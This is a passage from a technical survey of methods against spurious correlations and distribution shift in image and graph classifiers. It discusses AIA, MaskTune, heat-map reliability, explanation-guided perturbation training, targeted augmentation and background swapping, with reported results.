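DIR, GREA, CIGA and GALA mainly address correlation shift, in which the test graphs contain remainders seen in training but the link between remainder and label has changed. Test graphs can also contain new remainders, such as a new kind of base attached to a house. Sui, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift*, call this covariate shift. Swapping existing remainders does not create new ones, so a network that has learned to separate houses from trees may still fail on a different base.

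Their formal definition holds $P(G\mid Y)$, the distribution of graphs within each class, fixed while the overall distribution $P(G)$ changes. Taken literally, that would allow only the proportions of the classes to change. The usual definition holds $P(Y\mid G)$ fixed instead, and this fits their examples. They measure the size of the shift by

$$\mathrm{GCS} = \frac12 \int_{\mathcal S} \big|P_{\text{train}}(g) - P_{\text{test}}(g)\big|\,dg,$$

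where $\mathcal S$ contains the graphs that can occur in only one of the two distributions. The measure is 0 if the same graphs can occur in both and 1 if none can.

Their method, Adversarial Invariant Augmentation (AIA), trains two networks that produce masks for nodes and edges. One produces $M_{\text{sta}}$, which scores how likely each part is to be label-relevant. The other produces $M_{\text{adv}}$, which tries to raise the classifier's loss without moving the graph's embedding too far. AIA combines them as

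$$\widetilde M = M_{\text{sta}} + (1 - M_{\text{sta}})\,M_{\text{adv}} .$$

If the adversary gives two edges a weight of 0.2 each, the edge with a relevance score of 0.9 ends up with a weight of 0.92, while the edge with a score of 0.1 ends up with only 0.28. The adversary therefore mostly corrupts the edges scored as less relevant to the label, in the way that harms the classifier most.

When planted motifs were attached to bases absent from training, the methods built for changed correlations did worse than ordinary training (ERM). ERM reached 68.7%, compared with 66.4% for CIGA, 62.1% for DIR and 56.7% for GREA. Dropping edges at random gave 45.1%. AIA reached 73.6%, the best of the 17 methods compared, though its results varied by about five points between runs. In an ablation, AIA with random masks in place of the adversary's also beat ERM, but by less.

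AIA can only weaken nodes and edges that already exist, so it can damage a ladder in many ways but cannot produce a wheel. It also learns $M_{\text{sta}}$ from the training labels, so a strong shortcut can end up in the protected part, as in GREA.

Zeng and Gan (2025), in *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, found that AIA's embeddings of the two parts overlapped on a set of molecules. Their extension, MPAIACL, adds a contrastive loss that moves the label-relevant part's embedding toward the augmented graph's and away from the remainder's. They report that accuracy was higher where the two parts were more distinct. But clear separation does not show that the method has correctly identified which part is label-relevant, because the two parts can be equally distinct when they are swapped.

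### Checking that the network still responds when it should

A network can pass a test of invariance by ignoring everything outside a familiar core, even parts that change the correct answer. Dong and Qin (2026) measured this in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*. Their network had to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes at the lowest total weight, by deciding for each edge whether it belongs to the tree. They chose this task because every correct answer can be calculated.

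Attaching a new subgraph by a single edge never changes which original edges are in the tree, because no cycle passes through the connection. A second connecting edge creates a cycle and can push an original edge out of the tree. Dong and Qin selected cases where this happened. As a second control, they attached nothing and instead lowered the weight of an edge in the original graph enough to bring it into the tree.

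They then trained a graph transformer, a network that can relate any part of a graph to any other, to keep its predictions the same when material was attached by a single edge. They tried three training objectives on 16-node graphs with attachments of the same size. The share of cases in which a harmless attachment changed a prediction fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But the network had become less sensitive to attached material in general, and its response to two-edge attachments that did change the correct answer fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

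The other control did not reveal this loss. The network still responded to about 99.5% of the weight changes inside the original graph, so a researcher who used only that control would have concluded that the invariance had no downside. Dong and Qin recommend controls that add material in the same way as the training edits. For a molecule classifier trained by swapping scaffolds, a comparable control would be a new scaffold that contains a second functional group and changes the property.

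Dong and Qin avoided the loss of sensitivity by running the network that had no invariance training separately on each block of the graph, meaning each piece that stays connected when any one node is removed. Attaching a part by a single edge adds new blocks but doesn't change the existing ones. Running the network block by block eliminated every observed violation and preserved both accuracy and the responses to real changes. They based the split on a theorem about spanning trees instead of a learned mask, and they offer it as a point of reference, not a general method.

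## Masking what a trained model relies on

Most of the graph methods keep the parts of an input that score as important and corrupt the rest. MaskTune, a method for images, hides the parts that a trained network relies on most. The first cue a network learns is often a shortcut, and hiding it should push the network to use other cues.

### From heat map to mask

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) starts with a network fully trained by ERM. It computes a heat map for each training image, blacks out the pixels with the highest values, and trains the network a little longer on the masked images with their original labels. The method does not require anyone to identify the shortcut or label groups.

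The heat map comes from a technique called xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The later layers of an image network divide the picture into a coarse grid and apply many feature detectors at each position. If $F^k_{uv}$ is the response of detector $k$ at position $(u,v)$, the map is

$$A_{uv} = \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_{uv},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a weighted average of the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that detector's responses. A position scores high if the detectors that respond there raise the score of the class the network predicts, even when that prediction is wrong. The importance score therefore measures the model's reliance.

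MaskTune sets a pixel to zero if its heat-map value exceeds $\mu + 2\sigma$, the mean plus two standard deviations of that image's heat map. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tried lower thresholds, which removed too much of the picture, and $\mu + 3\sigma$, which removed very little. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of any set of numbers lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. One round of masking can therefore hide a small mark completely, but not a background that fills most of the photograph.

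The extra training lasts one epoch (a single pass through the data) at a low learning rate, such as the final rate used in ERM. With more epochs or a higher rate, the network lost features that it had learned from intact images and still needed for classifying them afterwards.

### Results in 2022

The first test used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In training, 99% of the images in the first class had a small blue square in the corner, compared with 1% in the second. In the test set, every digit from 5 to 9 had the square and no others did. MaskTune classified 98.3% of these images correctly, compared with 59.1% for masking windows of random size and position. The square suits the method because it is small and doesn't overlap the digit. With two planted patches, one round of masking reached 24.7% accuracy, and a second round that added to the first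 masks reached 97.0%.

On CelebA, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 47.2% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%. The best earlier method that used no group labels, even for choosing its settings, had reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cleaned the Waterbirds data before testing on it, because some backgrounds already contained birds and some landbirds were labelled "waterbird". On the corrected images, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% for ERM, 86.4% for MaskTune and 89.3% for GroupDRO, which uses group labels. ERM's score was about 21 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original data, so cleaning the data, together with any differences in training, may have raised accuracy more than masking did.

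MaskTune was also tested on ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet whose test images have swapped backgrounds. With backgrounds from random classes, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.6%, although an earlier method had reached 81.1%. With a different background from the correct class, it rose from 89.8% to 91.1%. The gap between the two tests, which measures how much a misleading background lowers accuracy, shrank only from 14.2 to 12.5 points. Most of the reliance on backgrounds therefore remained, as expected when the mask covers at most a fifth of the image.

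On the full ImageNet, which had no planted shortcut, accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%. It rose sharply on some classes, such as "missile" (from 25% to 80%) and "crane" (from 44% to 82%), so the losses on other classes must have been larger in total.

### If the network learned the core feature first

MaskTune cannot determine whether the region it hides is spurious. In the ImageNet network that Wang and colleagues studied, masking what the network relied on would usually have hidden a core feature. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the network ends up using both features. If it first recognizes a cow by its head, masking the head makes it learn to use the texture of the skin as well.

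The earlier two-feature example shows when this reply works. The figures come from direct calculation and assume squared loss, no penalty on weights and enough fine-tuning for the weights to settle. ERM gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.667 and the core feature 0.167. If fine-tuning sets the spurious feature to zero in every training example, its weight receives no gradient and stays at 0.667, while the core weight rises to 0.5. The model uses both features but still relies more on the spurious one. Its accuracy when the spurious link reverses improves from 9.0% to 39.1%.

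Suppose instead that the core feature is the less noisy of the two, so ERM gives it a weight of 0.667. Masking then hides the core feature and raises the spurious weight from 0.167 to 0.5. As a result, accuracy falls from 91.0% to 60.9% when the link between the spurious feature and the label is reversed. Learning a second feature can therefore do real damage if that feature is spurious, like the grass, though it is harmless if the feature belongs to the cow, like its skin.

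A deep network can change more than this linear model because the same internal weights process many features. In the digit experiment, the network almost entirely stopped following the blue square. The remaining feature, the shape of the digit, was enough to determine the label.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues support their argument with a proposition. If training always finds the least complex model that fits the data, and the model trained after masking also fits the data, then the second model is at least as complex as the first. If the second model were simpler, the first round of training would have found it. But the two models could be equally complex, or even identical. A model could also become more complex by memorizing exceptions or learning a second shortcut, so the result gives no reason to expect the new feature to be core.

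Their other use of the method relies on both features. They keep the original and the fine-tuned network, multiply the probabilities the two give to a class, and withhold an answer when the product is low. If one network recognizes cows by the grass and the other by the animal, the pair answers confidently only when both are present. For linear models with the smallest possible weights, they prove that the two models agree on a new input exactly when the masked feature has the value that the other features would have predicted in the training data. When the pair answered about 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it got 6.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 7.0% for the best earlier method. These were ordinary test images, so the experiment did not test whether the pair withholds answers when a shortcut fails.

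Other image methods do the opposite and protect the regions that score as most important. KeepAugment, which Gong and colleagues published in 2020, uses a heat map to keep important regions intact while it cuts or distorts the rest of a training image. SaliencyMix, from the same year, pastes the most salient patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels. Keeping the important regions avoids training on images that no longer show the object, but it also preserves any shortcut the network already relies on.

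*SaliencyDecor* (2026) masks the least salient features during training and trains the network to give consistent answers. Accuracy was 95.12% with 25% of the features masked, 94.75% with 50% and 94.96% with 75%. These differences are under half a point, so many of the features scored as unimportant were unnecessary for the ordinary test. The results would look the same if the network relied on a spurious feature that still predicted the label in the test data.

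### Later tests of MaskTune

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, tested whether networks trained by ERM focus on the spurious part of an image. On Waterbirds, the bird received a higher average heat-map score than the background. On Dominoes, which joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, the digit scored higher, even though the photograph determines the label and the digit only accompanies it. In both cases, this pattern was strongest on the examples with the lowest loss. They conclude that the network focuses more on whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole data set.

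Dominoes should therefore suit MaskTune, but in their experiments MaskTune reached a worst-group accuracy of only 65.8%, compared with 72.8% for ERM. Correctly guessing which part the network relies on was evidently not enough. On CelebA, MaskTune reached 79.4%, close to the original result, and ERM reached 41.7%. However, they balanced the classes when reproducing MaskTune, which may account for some of the gain.

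Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024). They chose each method's settings by average validation accuracy, as someone who did not know the shortcut would have to. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, or worst-class accuracy for the last two data sets, which have no group labels. Their own method, TAB, trains one network, finds examples whose loss changed unusually during training, and repeats those examples when training a second network.

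| Data set | ERM | MaskTune | TAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, even or odd | 56.0 | 72.8 | 81.9 |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 47.0 | 13.9 | 63.3 |
| Waterbirds | 44.9 | 35.7 | 55.9 |
| CelebA, 15% of the training data | 34.8 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| BAR, actions in typical scenes | 29.6 | 17.6 | 38.9 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 16.7 | 10.0 | 18.9 |

MaskTune did worse than ERM on four of the six tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the losses on BAR and the ten-class digits to masks that removed relevant features. When the spurious cue is a digit's colour, hiding the coloured pixels also hides the digit. That can't be the whole explanation, because MaskTune helped on the even-or-odd task, which uses the same kind of image.

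The choice of threshold explains part of the difference from the original results. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report how much better each method would have done with the best available setting. That ratio implies that MaskTune could have reached roughly 54% on Waterbirds, above ERM's best of about 46%. But selecting by average accuracy led to a different setting, because the validation data also contained the shortcut. On the ten-class digits, MaskTune would have remained well below ERM even with the best setting.

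*TExplain* (2023) reports better results with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with ERM, 91.7% with random masking and 95.2% with MaskTune. ERM's results varied by 8.1 points between runs and MaskTune's by 5.3, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether choosing masks by importance helps.

### Cues without a location of their own

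Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that MaskTune may fail when a camera or medical scanner changes every pixel almost imperceptibly. If this cue contributed equally at every position, the heat map would be flat, no value would exceed the threshold, and MaskTune would mask nothing. If the map had peaks for other reasons, at least four fifths of the image would still contain the cue after masking.

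The JPEG and camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are cues of this kind, and they occur in standard data without anyone planting them. The association between an image's class and its JPEG settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both values are small, but networks trained on the larger version encoded more information about the settings, and their predictions changed more when the settings changed.

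Stojnić and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by corrupting whole images. Blurring reduced sensitivity to traces of processing, such as compression and resizing, but had little effect on sensitivity to traces of the camera. Combining random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both. It also raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of that improvement may come from relying less on colour in general, since sketches have little colour.

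This corruption uses no importance score. It works because it changes all copies of a cue together, as shared noise did in the linear example. Someone still has to judge that the task doesn't require colour or fine detail, which would be a poor assumption if two birds differed only in plumage.

Another option is to mask strong features inside the network. Stojnić and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the JPEG settings from a network's internal features after only two of its five blocks of layers. This information faded in the deeper blocks of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept growing in one trained on images whose JPEG settings strongly correlated with their classes.

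Representation Self-Challenging (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) zeroes internal features throughout training. It computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the features near the network's output, sets the features with the highest gradients to zero, and updates the network using the loss on the rest. If the network has combined a cue spread across thousands of pixels into a few internal features, zeroing those features could remove the cue where a mask on the image could not. But the gradient only measures how much the network relies on a feature, so the method zeroes strong core features as well as spurious ones.

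Internal features can also mix core and spurious information. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) measured this on a version of Dominoes by replacing either the photograph or the digit and comparing how much each change affected a feature. At each position in the network's grid, features mostly responded to one or the other. The network then averages each feature over all positions, and these averages depended on both the photograph and the digit. Muting an average therefore removes both kinds of information.

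Their method, DAR, replaces the plain average with a learned weighting of the positions. It learns the weights, along with a new final layer, from a small data set in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. With networks trained from scratch, DAR reached 79.0% accuracy on Dominoes examples that break the spurious link, compared with 75.6% for retraining only the final layer. On Waterbirds the figures were 74.6% and 73.3%. DAR gave no advantage on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

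A shortcut's location therefore limits how much any spatial mask can achieve. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) designs its experiments around the same distinction and predicts that masking will help on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is in the background, and hurt on CelebA, where gender is visible in the face. MaskTune's original gain on CelebA does not fit that prediction, perhaps because its masks can fall anywhere, including on the face.

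### How far to trust a heat map

Even for a visible, local shortcut, MaskTune depends on the heat map pointing to the right place. A demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the corner of every training image of a car and no image of a cat. On test images with the square, a Grad-CAM map peaked on the square every time, and a simpler gradient map did so 96% of the time. On images without the square, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and the simpler map did so 56% of the time.

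In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), by contrast, Grad-CAM gave no hint of why a network misclassified a sheep. The network had learned to recognize sheep by a planted patch, which this image lacked, but the heat map highlighted the animal. Heat maps may therefore reveal a missing cue in some cases but not in others. MaskTune is less exposed to this problem because it computes its maps on training images, most of which contain the shortcut.

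The most systematic of these tests is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They called a network spurious if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared the two networks' explanations, using four gradient-based heat maps (not including Grad-CAM) and two other kinds of explanation.

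Researchers could use the heat maps to confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes if they knew what to look for and used images that contained it. The heat maps were less effective for the blur. Someone unaware of the signal might inspect only images without it, and on those images the methods could not reliably distinguish a network that relied on the signal from a normal one. The heat maps could also suggest reliance on a signal that the network did not use.

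In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem if they had not been told about the signal. Among those who had been told, only an explanation based on named concepts helped, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious features.

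These results are less damaging for MaskTune than for a human inspector, who has to recognize a hospital tag as spurious. A high score at the tag's position is enough for MaskTune to hide it. The false alarms and the poor results on blur still matter, because they lead to masks in the wrong place.

Researchers often check a heat map by deleting the pixels it ranks as most important and measuring how far the network's score for the class falls. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, point out that the score may fall only because the network has never seen an image with missing pixels. They trained networks on images with random pixels and squares set to zero, then deleted pixels either from the most important down or from the least important up. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means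 the heat map better reflects what the network relies on.

On photographs of food, training with random masking raised the gap for a method called integrated gradients from 11.6 to 67.7, while the gap for another method, squared SmoothGrad, stayed at about 31. This reversed which method scored higher, so a deletion test on an ordinary network could select the wrong heat map. The random masking lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5%.

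### Newer ways to use the maps

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also use a heat map but do not assume that its high scores mark the shortcut. For each image, they mask a growing share of the lowest-scoring pixels until the loss rises sharply, and use that point to separate the predictive part from the rest. They then combine the presumed core part of one image with the presumed spurious part of an image from another class, give the result the first image's label, and retrain the network's final layer. They do this once assuming the predictive part is core and once assuming it is spurious, and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data.

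The DaC method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on Dominoes, compared with 70.8% and 72.8% for ERM. The predictive part was core on Waterbirds and spurious on Dominoes, so a rule that always treated it as core, or always as spurious, would have been wrong on one of them. The heat map didn't show which case applied, so DaC relied on group labels in the validation data to determine this.

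Another approach compares heat maps from several networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scores each region by whether its importance for the task resembles its importance for predicting a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, or its importance in a less biased network. It then weakens the regions that resemble those used to predict the sensitive attribute. In one of its tests, average performance fell and worst-group accuracy changed inconsistently. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts such maps into several recurring patterns, because averaging over the whole data set can hide shortcuts that appear in different places. The patterns remained similar when the comparison networks were retrained. Both methods require someone to name the sensitive attribute in advance.

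Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared several correction methods when counterexamples to the shortcut were scarce in both training and validation data. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds training images edited to break the spurious link, was the most consistent. Sorting images into groups by clustering their heat maps worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very uneven. With so few counterexamples, validation data was also unreliable for choosing a method's settings.

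The strongest recent results without group labels come from CHORD (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the images intact. CHORD uses several pretrained networks to find examples that look unusual for their class. It tests whether removing the difference between the usual and unusual examples moves the unusual ones back toward their class, then gives those examples more weight when it retrains the final layer. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* reports worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA for CHORD, compared with 86.4% and 78.0% for MaskTune.

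The Waterbirds comparison has two flaws. First, the MaskTune figure matches the one Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained on their corrected images, but the ERM figure, 72.6%, is far below the 80.8% they obtained for ERM. The MaskTune and ERM figures therefore probably come from different versions of the data. Second, CHORD retrains its final layer on the balanced validation images, so it learns from data in which the shortcut no longer works, even though it does not use the group labels.

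## Perturbing regions that people have marked as irrelevant

A heat map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not whether it should rely on them. Someone who knows what a gull looks like can mark the sea around it as irrelevant, and training can then corrupt the sea and leave the bird intact. The importance score here is a judgement of relevance, usually 0 or 1 for each pixel. A person makes this judgement, or a segmentation model does, which is a network that finds the outlines of objects.

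### Perturbing marked pixels or penalizing their gradients

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, treat such outlines as a robustness problem. In this line of work, an explanation is a mask $m$ that equals 1 at every pixel a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The network's answer should not depend on those pixels, so they minimize

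$$\sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

The method is adversarial training confined to the marked region, where the perturbation $\epsilon$ can change each pixel by at most $\kappa$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight the perturbed images get.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three substitutes. The simplest averages the loss over random noise. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the marked pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range that contains every output the marked pixels could produce, then trains on the worst case in that range. IBP works poorly on large networks.

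The older approach, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the images alone and adds a penalty on the network's gradients at the marked pixels:

$$\lambda \sum_n \big\| m_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n)\big\|^2 .$$

Like the penalty that Bishop derived from small noise, this one constrains only the slopes at the training inputs. Suppose a shortcut $s$ is 0 in every photograph of a gull and 1 in every other photograph, and the network's output is $\cos(\pi s)$. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, but the network relies entirely on the shortcut, with an output of 1 for gulls and $-1$ for everything else. Perturbing $s$ by up to 1 would reveal this reliance.

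Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting smooth functions to data. When the slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, they prove a lower bound on how much the output changes away from those points. This bound becomes small only if the fitted functions are very smooth. Neural networks usually have no separate smoothness setting for the shortcut, so strong smoothing also weakens the response to core features.

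With perturbation training, the largest possible change is proportional to the distance along the shortcut from an input to the nearest input where the model has low loss. Better perturbation training shortens this distance without extra smoothing. In a two-dimensional test, IBP learned a nearly straight boundary that ignored the irrelevant coordinate. The gradient penalty produced a boundary that was straight near each training point but curved overall, until a strong penalty on the network's weights straightened it.

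Perturbing with random noise has the weakness shown in the earlier example with a hundred copies of a cue. Heo and colleagues show that if $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label, and the core feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$, the core feature gets a weight of only $K/(K+D)$.

In a linear model, an exact worst-case perturbation would avoid this. It lowers the margin by $\kappa\sum_j |w_j|$ over the marked features, and a model can't reduce that sum by spreading a fixed total weight over more copies. The advantage depends on finding the worst perturbation, which is hard in a deep network with a large marked region.

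### How the two approaches compare in practice

Heo and colleagues tested both approaches on images with known shortcuts. In their Decoy-MNIST data, half of each image is a handwritten digit and the other half is a decoy whose colour reveals the label. The two halves swap places at random, and at test time the decoy indicates a different label. The plant data contain photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. Networks had learned to use the nutrient solution in the background, so the test images replace that background with an average colour. In ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images, half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch.

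The table gives accuracy in percent on the worst class for the first two data sets, and on the worst combination of label and patch for ISIC.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
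| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Random noise did little on Decoy-MNIST, where every pixel of the decoy reveals the label. PGD did much better, as the linear calculation suggests, but still failed on about half of the worst class. Combining perturbation with the gradient penalty almost solved the task. The gradient penalty had reduced the network's sensitivity to the digit as well as to the decoy. IBP kept the network much more sensitive to the digit than to the decoy, but did not fully suppress the decoy.

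On ISIC, PGD with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 70.4%. ERM probably did well on cancerous images partly because they never had a patch. A clinic might still find the extra missed cancers unacceptable, and worst-group accuracy doesn't take that into account.

### Marking a million images by judging 5,000 features

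Outlining the irrelevant part of every training image takes a lot of work. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, reduced this work by asking people to judge a network's internal features instead of individual images. Their data set, Salient ImageNet-1M, uses five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These are the same 5,000 class-feature pairs, of which 630 were spurious.

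For each pair, five workers saw a description of the class and five images that strongly activated the feature, with heat maps showing where it was active. They also saw copies of the images altered to exaggerate the feature. Each worker judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer determined whether it was labeled core or spurious.

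The feature's heat map then served as a mask on other images of the class. As a check, workers judged whether 15 more heat maps for each pair all highlighted the same thing. A majority agreed that they did for 96.5% of core features and 86.8% of spurious ones. About 50,000 worker tasks produced more than a million masks this way. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious, so those classes had no core region to protect.

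Core Risk Minimization trains a network on

$$x^* = x + z\odot(1-c),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $c$ is near 1 in the core region and near 0 elsewhere, so that the noise $z$ falls mainly outside the core region. If an image has no mask, setting $c=1$ everywhere gives ordinary training. Singla and colleagues found that networks overfitted to the noise, which lowered accuracy on intact images, so they left some batches of images intact. They also tried a gradient penalty on the same region.

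The table gives accuracy in percent for a standard image network, averaged over four runs.

| Training method | Intact images | Noise outside the core region | Noise on the core region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 |
| Noise outside the core region | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 |

Combining the two methods raised accuracy with a noisy background by 12 points without lowering accuracy on intact images. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so a network could have learned to ignore noisy backgrounds while still relying on intact ones. The last column is a better test because the background is intact and the object is noisy. Accuracy there fell by three points, as expected if the network relies less on the background, but results varied by about that much between runs.

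Confining the corruption to the background seems to matter. Singla and colleagues also measured how much more 42 existing models relied on core regions than on the rest of the image, with a maximum score of 1. Residual networks averaged 0.44 after ordinary training and 0.38 after adversarial training, which perturbs the whole image.

Their data also include a case where the background is worth keeping. A flame counts as spurious because it is a separate object from the matchstick, but when it is bright enough to hide the match, it is the best evidence that a match is there.

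### Keeping the context that helps

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) separate useful context from accidental context. They want a model trained on data from several domains, such as wildlife cameras in different places, to work in new domains. An animal's shape indicates its species at every camera. Habitat varies between cameras but also helps predict the species, since wild elephants live in Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forest. The number of trees in view also varies between cameras, but it doesn't predict the species in general. Targeted augmentation randomizes details like the number of trees and keeps the habitat, which is a core feature here even though it is in the background.

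With few cameras, some of these details will match the habitat by chance, and more photographs from the same cameras won't break the coincidence. Gao and colleagues analyze this in a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ domains. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary by domain, useful and spurious together. Without augmentation, the expected extra error on new domains, compared with the best possible linear model, is at least

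$$E_0\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big),\qquad E_0=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ holds the effects of the useful domain features on the label, $\tau^2$ is the variance of features between domains, and $\gamma^2$ is the ratio of that variance to the variance within a domain. Randomizing every feature that varies by domain gives an extra error of exactly $E_0$ for any number of domains $D$, because it also randomizes useful features such as the habitat. With targeted augmentation, the extra error is at most proportional to $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough domains, and the bound depends on the number of useful domain features but not on the number of spurious ones.

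Their simulations used 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2=10$. For 200 domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of $E_0$ without augmentation and at most about 6% with targeted augmentation. This is one of the clearest positive results for corruption in many dimensions, but it assumes that someone can identify all 500 spurious features and randomize them without changing the 5 useful ones. In simulations with only 5,000 examples and few domains, even randomizing everything was better than no augmentation.

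Gao and colleagues couldn't exactly separate habitat from other details in real photographs, so they cut out each animal and pasted it only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. On iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, this raised macro F1 on new cameras from 30.2% to 36.5%. Macro F1 combines missed and false detections and gives every species equal weight. Pasting animals onto any background raised it to 34.7%, so most of the gain came from varying the backgrounds and the rest from preserving habitat.

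They did much the same with bird calls, which they mixed into other recordings from the same region. The score on new microphones rose from 27.8% to 37.8%, compared with 33.7% when they chose the recordings without regard to region. The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation raised CLIP's score on new cameras from 43.5% to 45.5%.

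Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, object that this approach needs masks and expert knowledge for every new task. They mix each training image with some of the pixels of an image from another domain and with that image's frequency strengths, which carry much of its colour and texture. This reached 36.3% on iWildCam and 38.3% on the bird calls, about the same as targeted augmentation. The method needs less expert knowledge, but it has to be trained on unlabelled data collected in advance from the new cameras and microphones, which Gao and colleagues did not use.

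### Swapping and generating backgrounds

If the background contains nothing useful, a simpler method is to replace all of it, along with every copy of a background cue.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) trained a small network to separate birds from backgrounds in Waterbirds, using only 287 images in which people had marked the patches showing the bird. A second network filled the holes that the birds left, although filling them with scrambled pixels often worked almost as well. During training, the method picks a class at random, takes a background from that class and pastes any bird onto it. It doesn't need background labels.

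They also removed every image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% for ERM and 27.6% for GroupDRO, which had no such images left to give extra weight. Background swapping reached 92.2%, while the best alternative, which used an exact outline of the bird in every training image, reached 79.1%.

This result shows that marked regions can provide information that the training examples lack. But Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test, because its test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the augmented training images closely resemble them. The background also carries no useful information by design, so swapping it has none of the drawbacks that Gao and colleagues found with habitats.

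Generative models can also create backgrounds that don't occur in the data. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) segments the object automatically, then uses an image generator to create four new backgrounds for it from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Contrastive learning trains the network to give an object similar embeddings on different backgrounds. The network is then trained with GroupDRO, which requires group labels.

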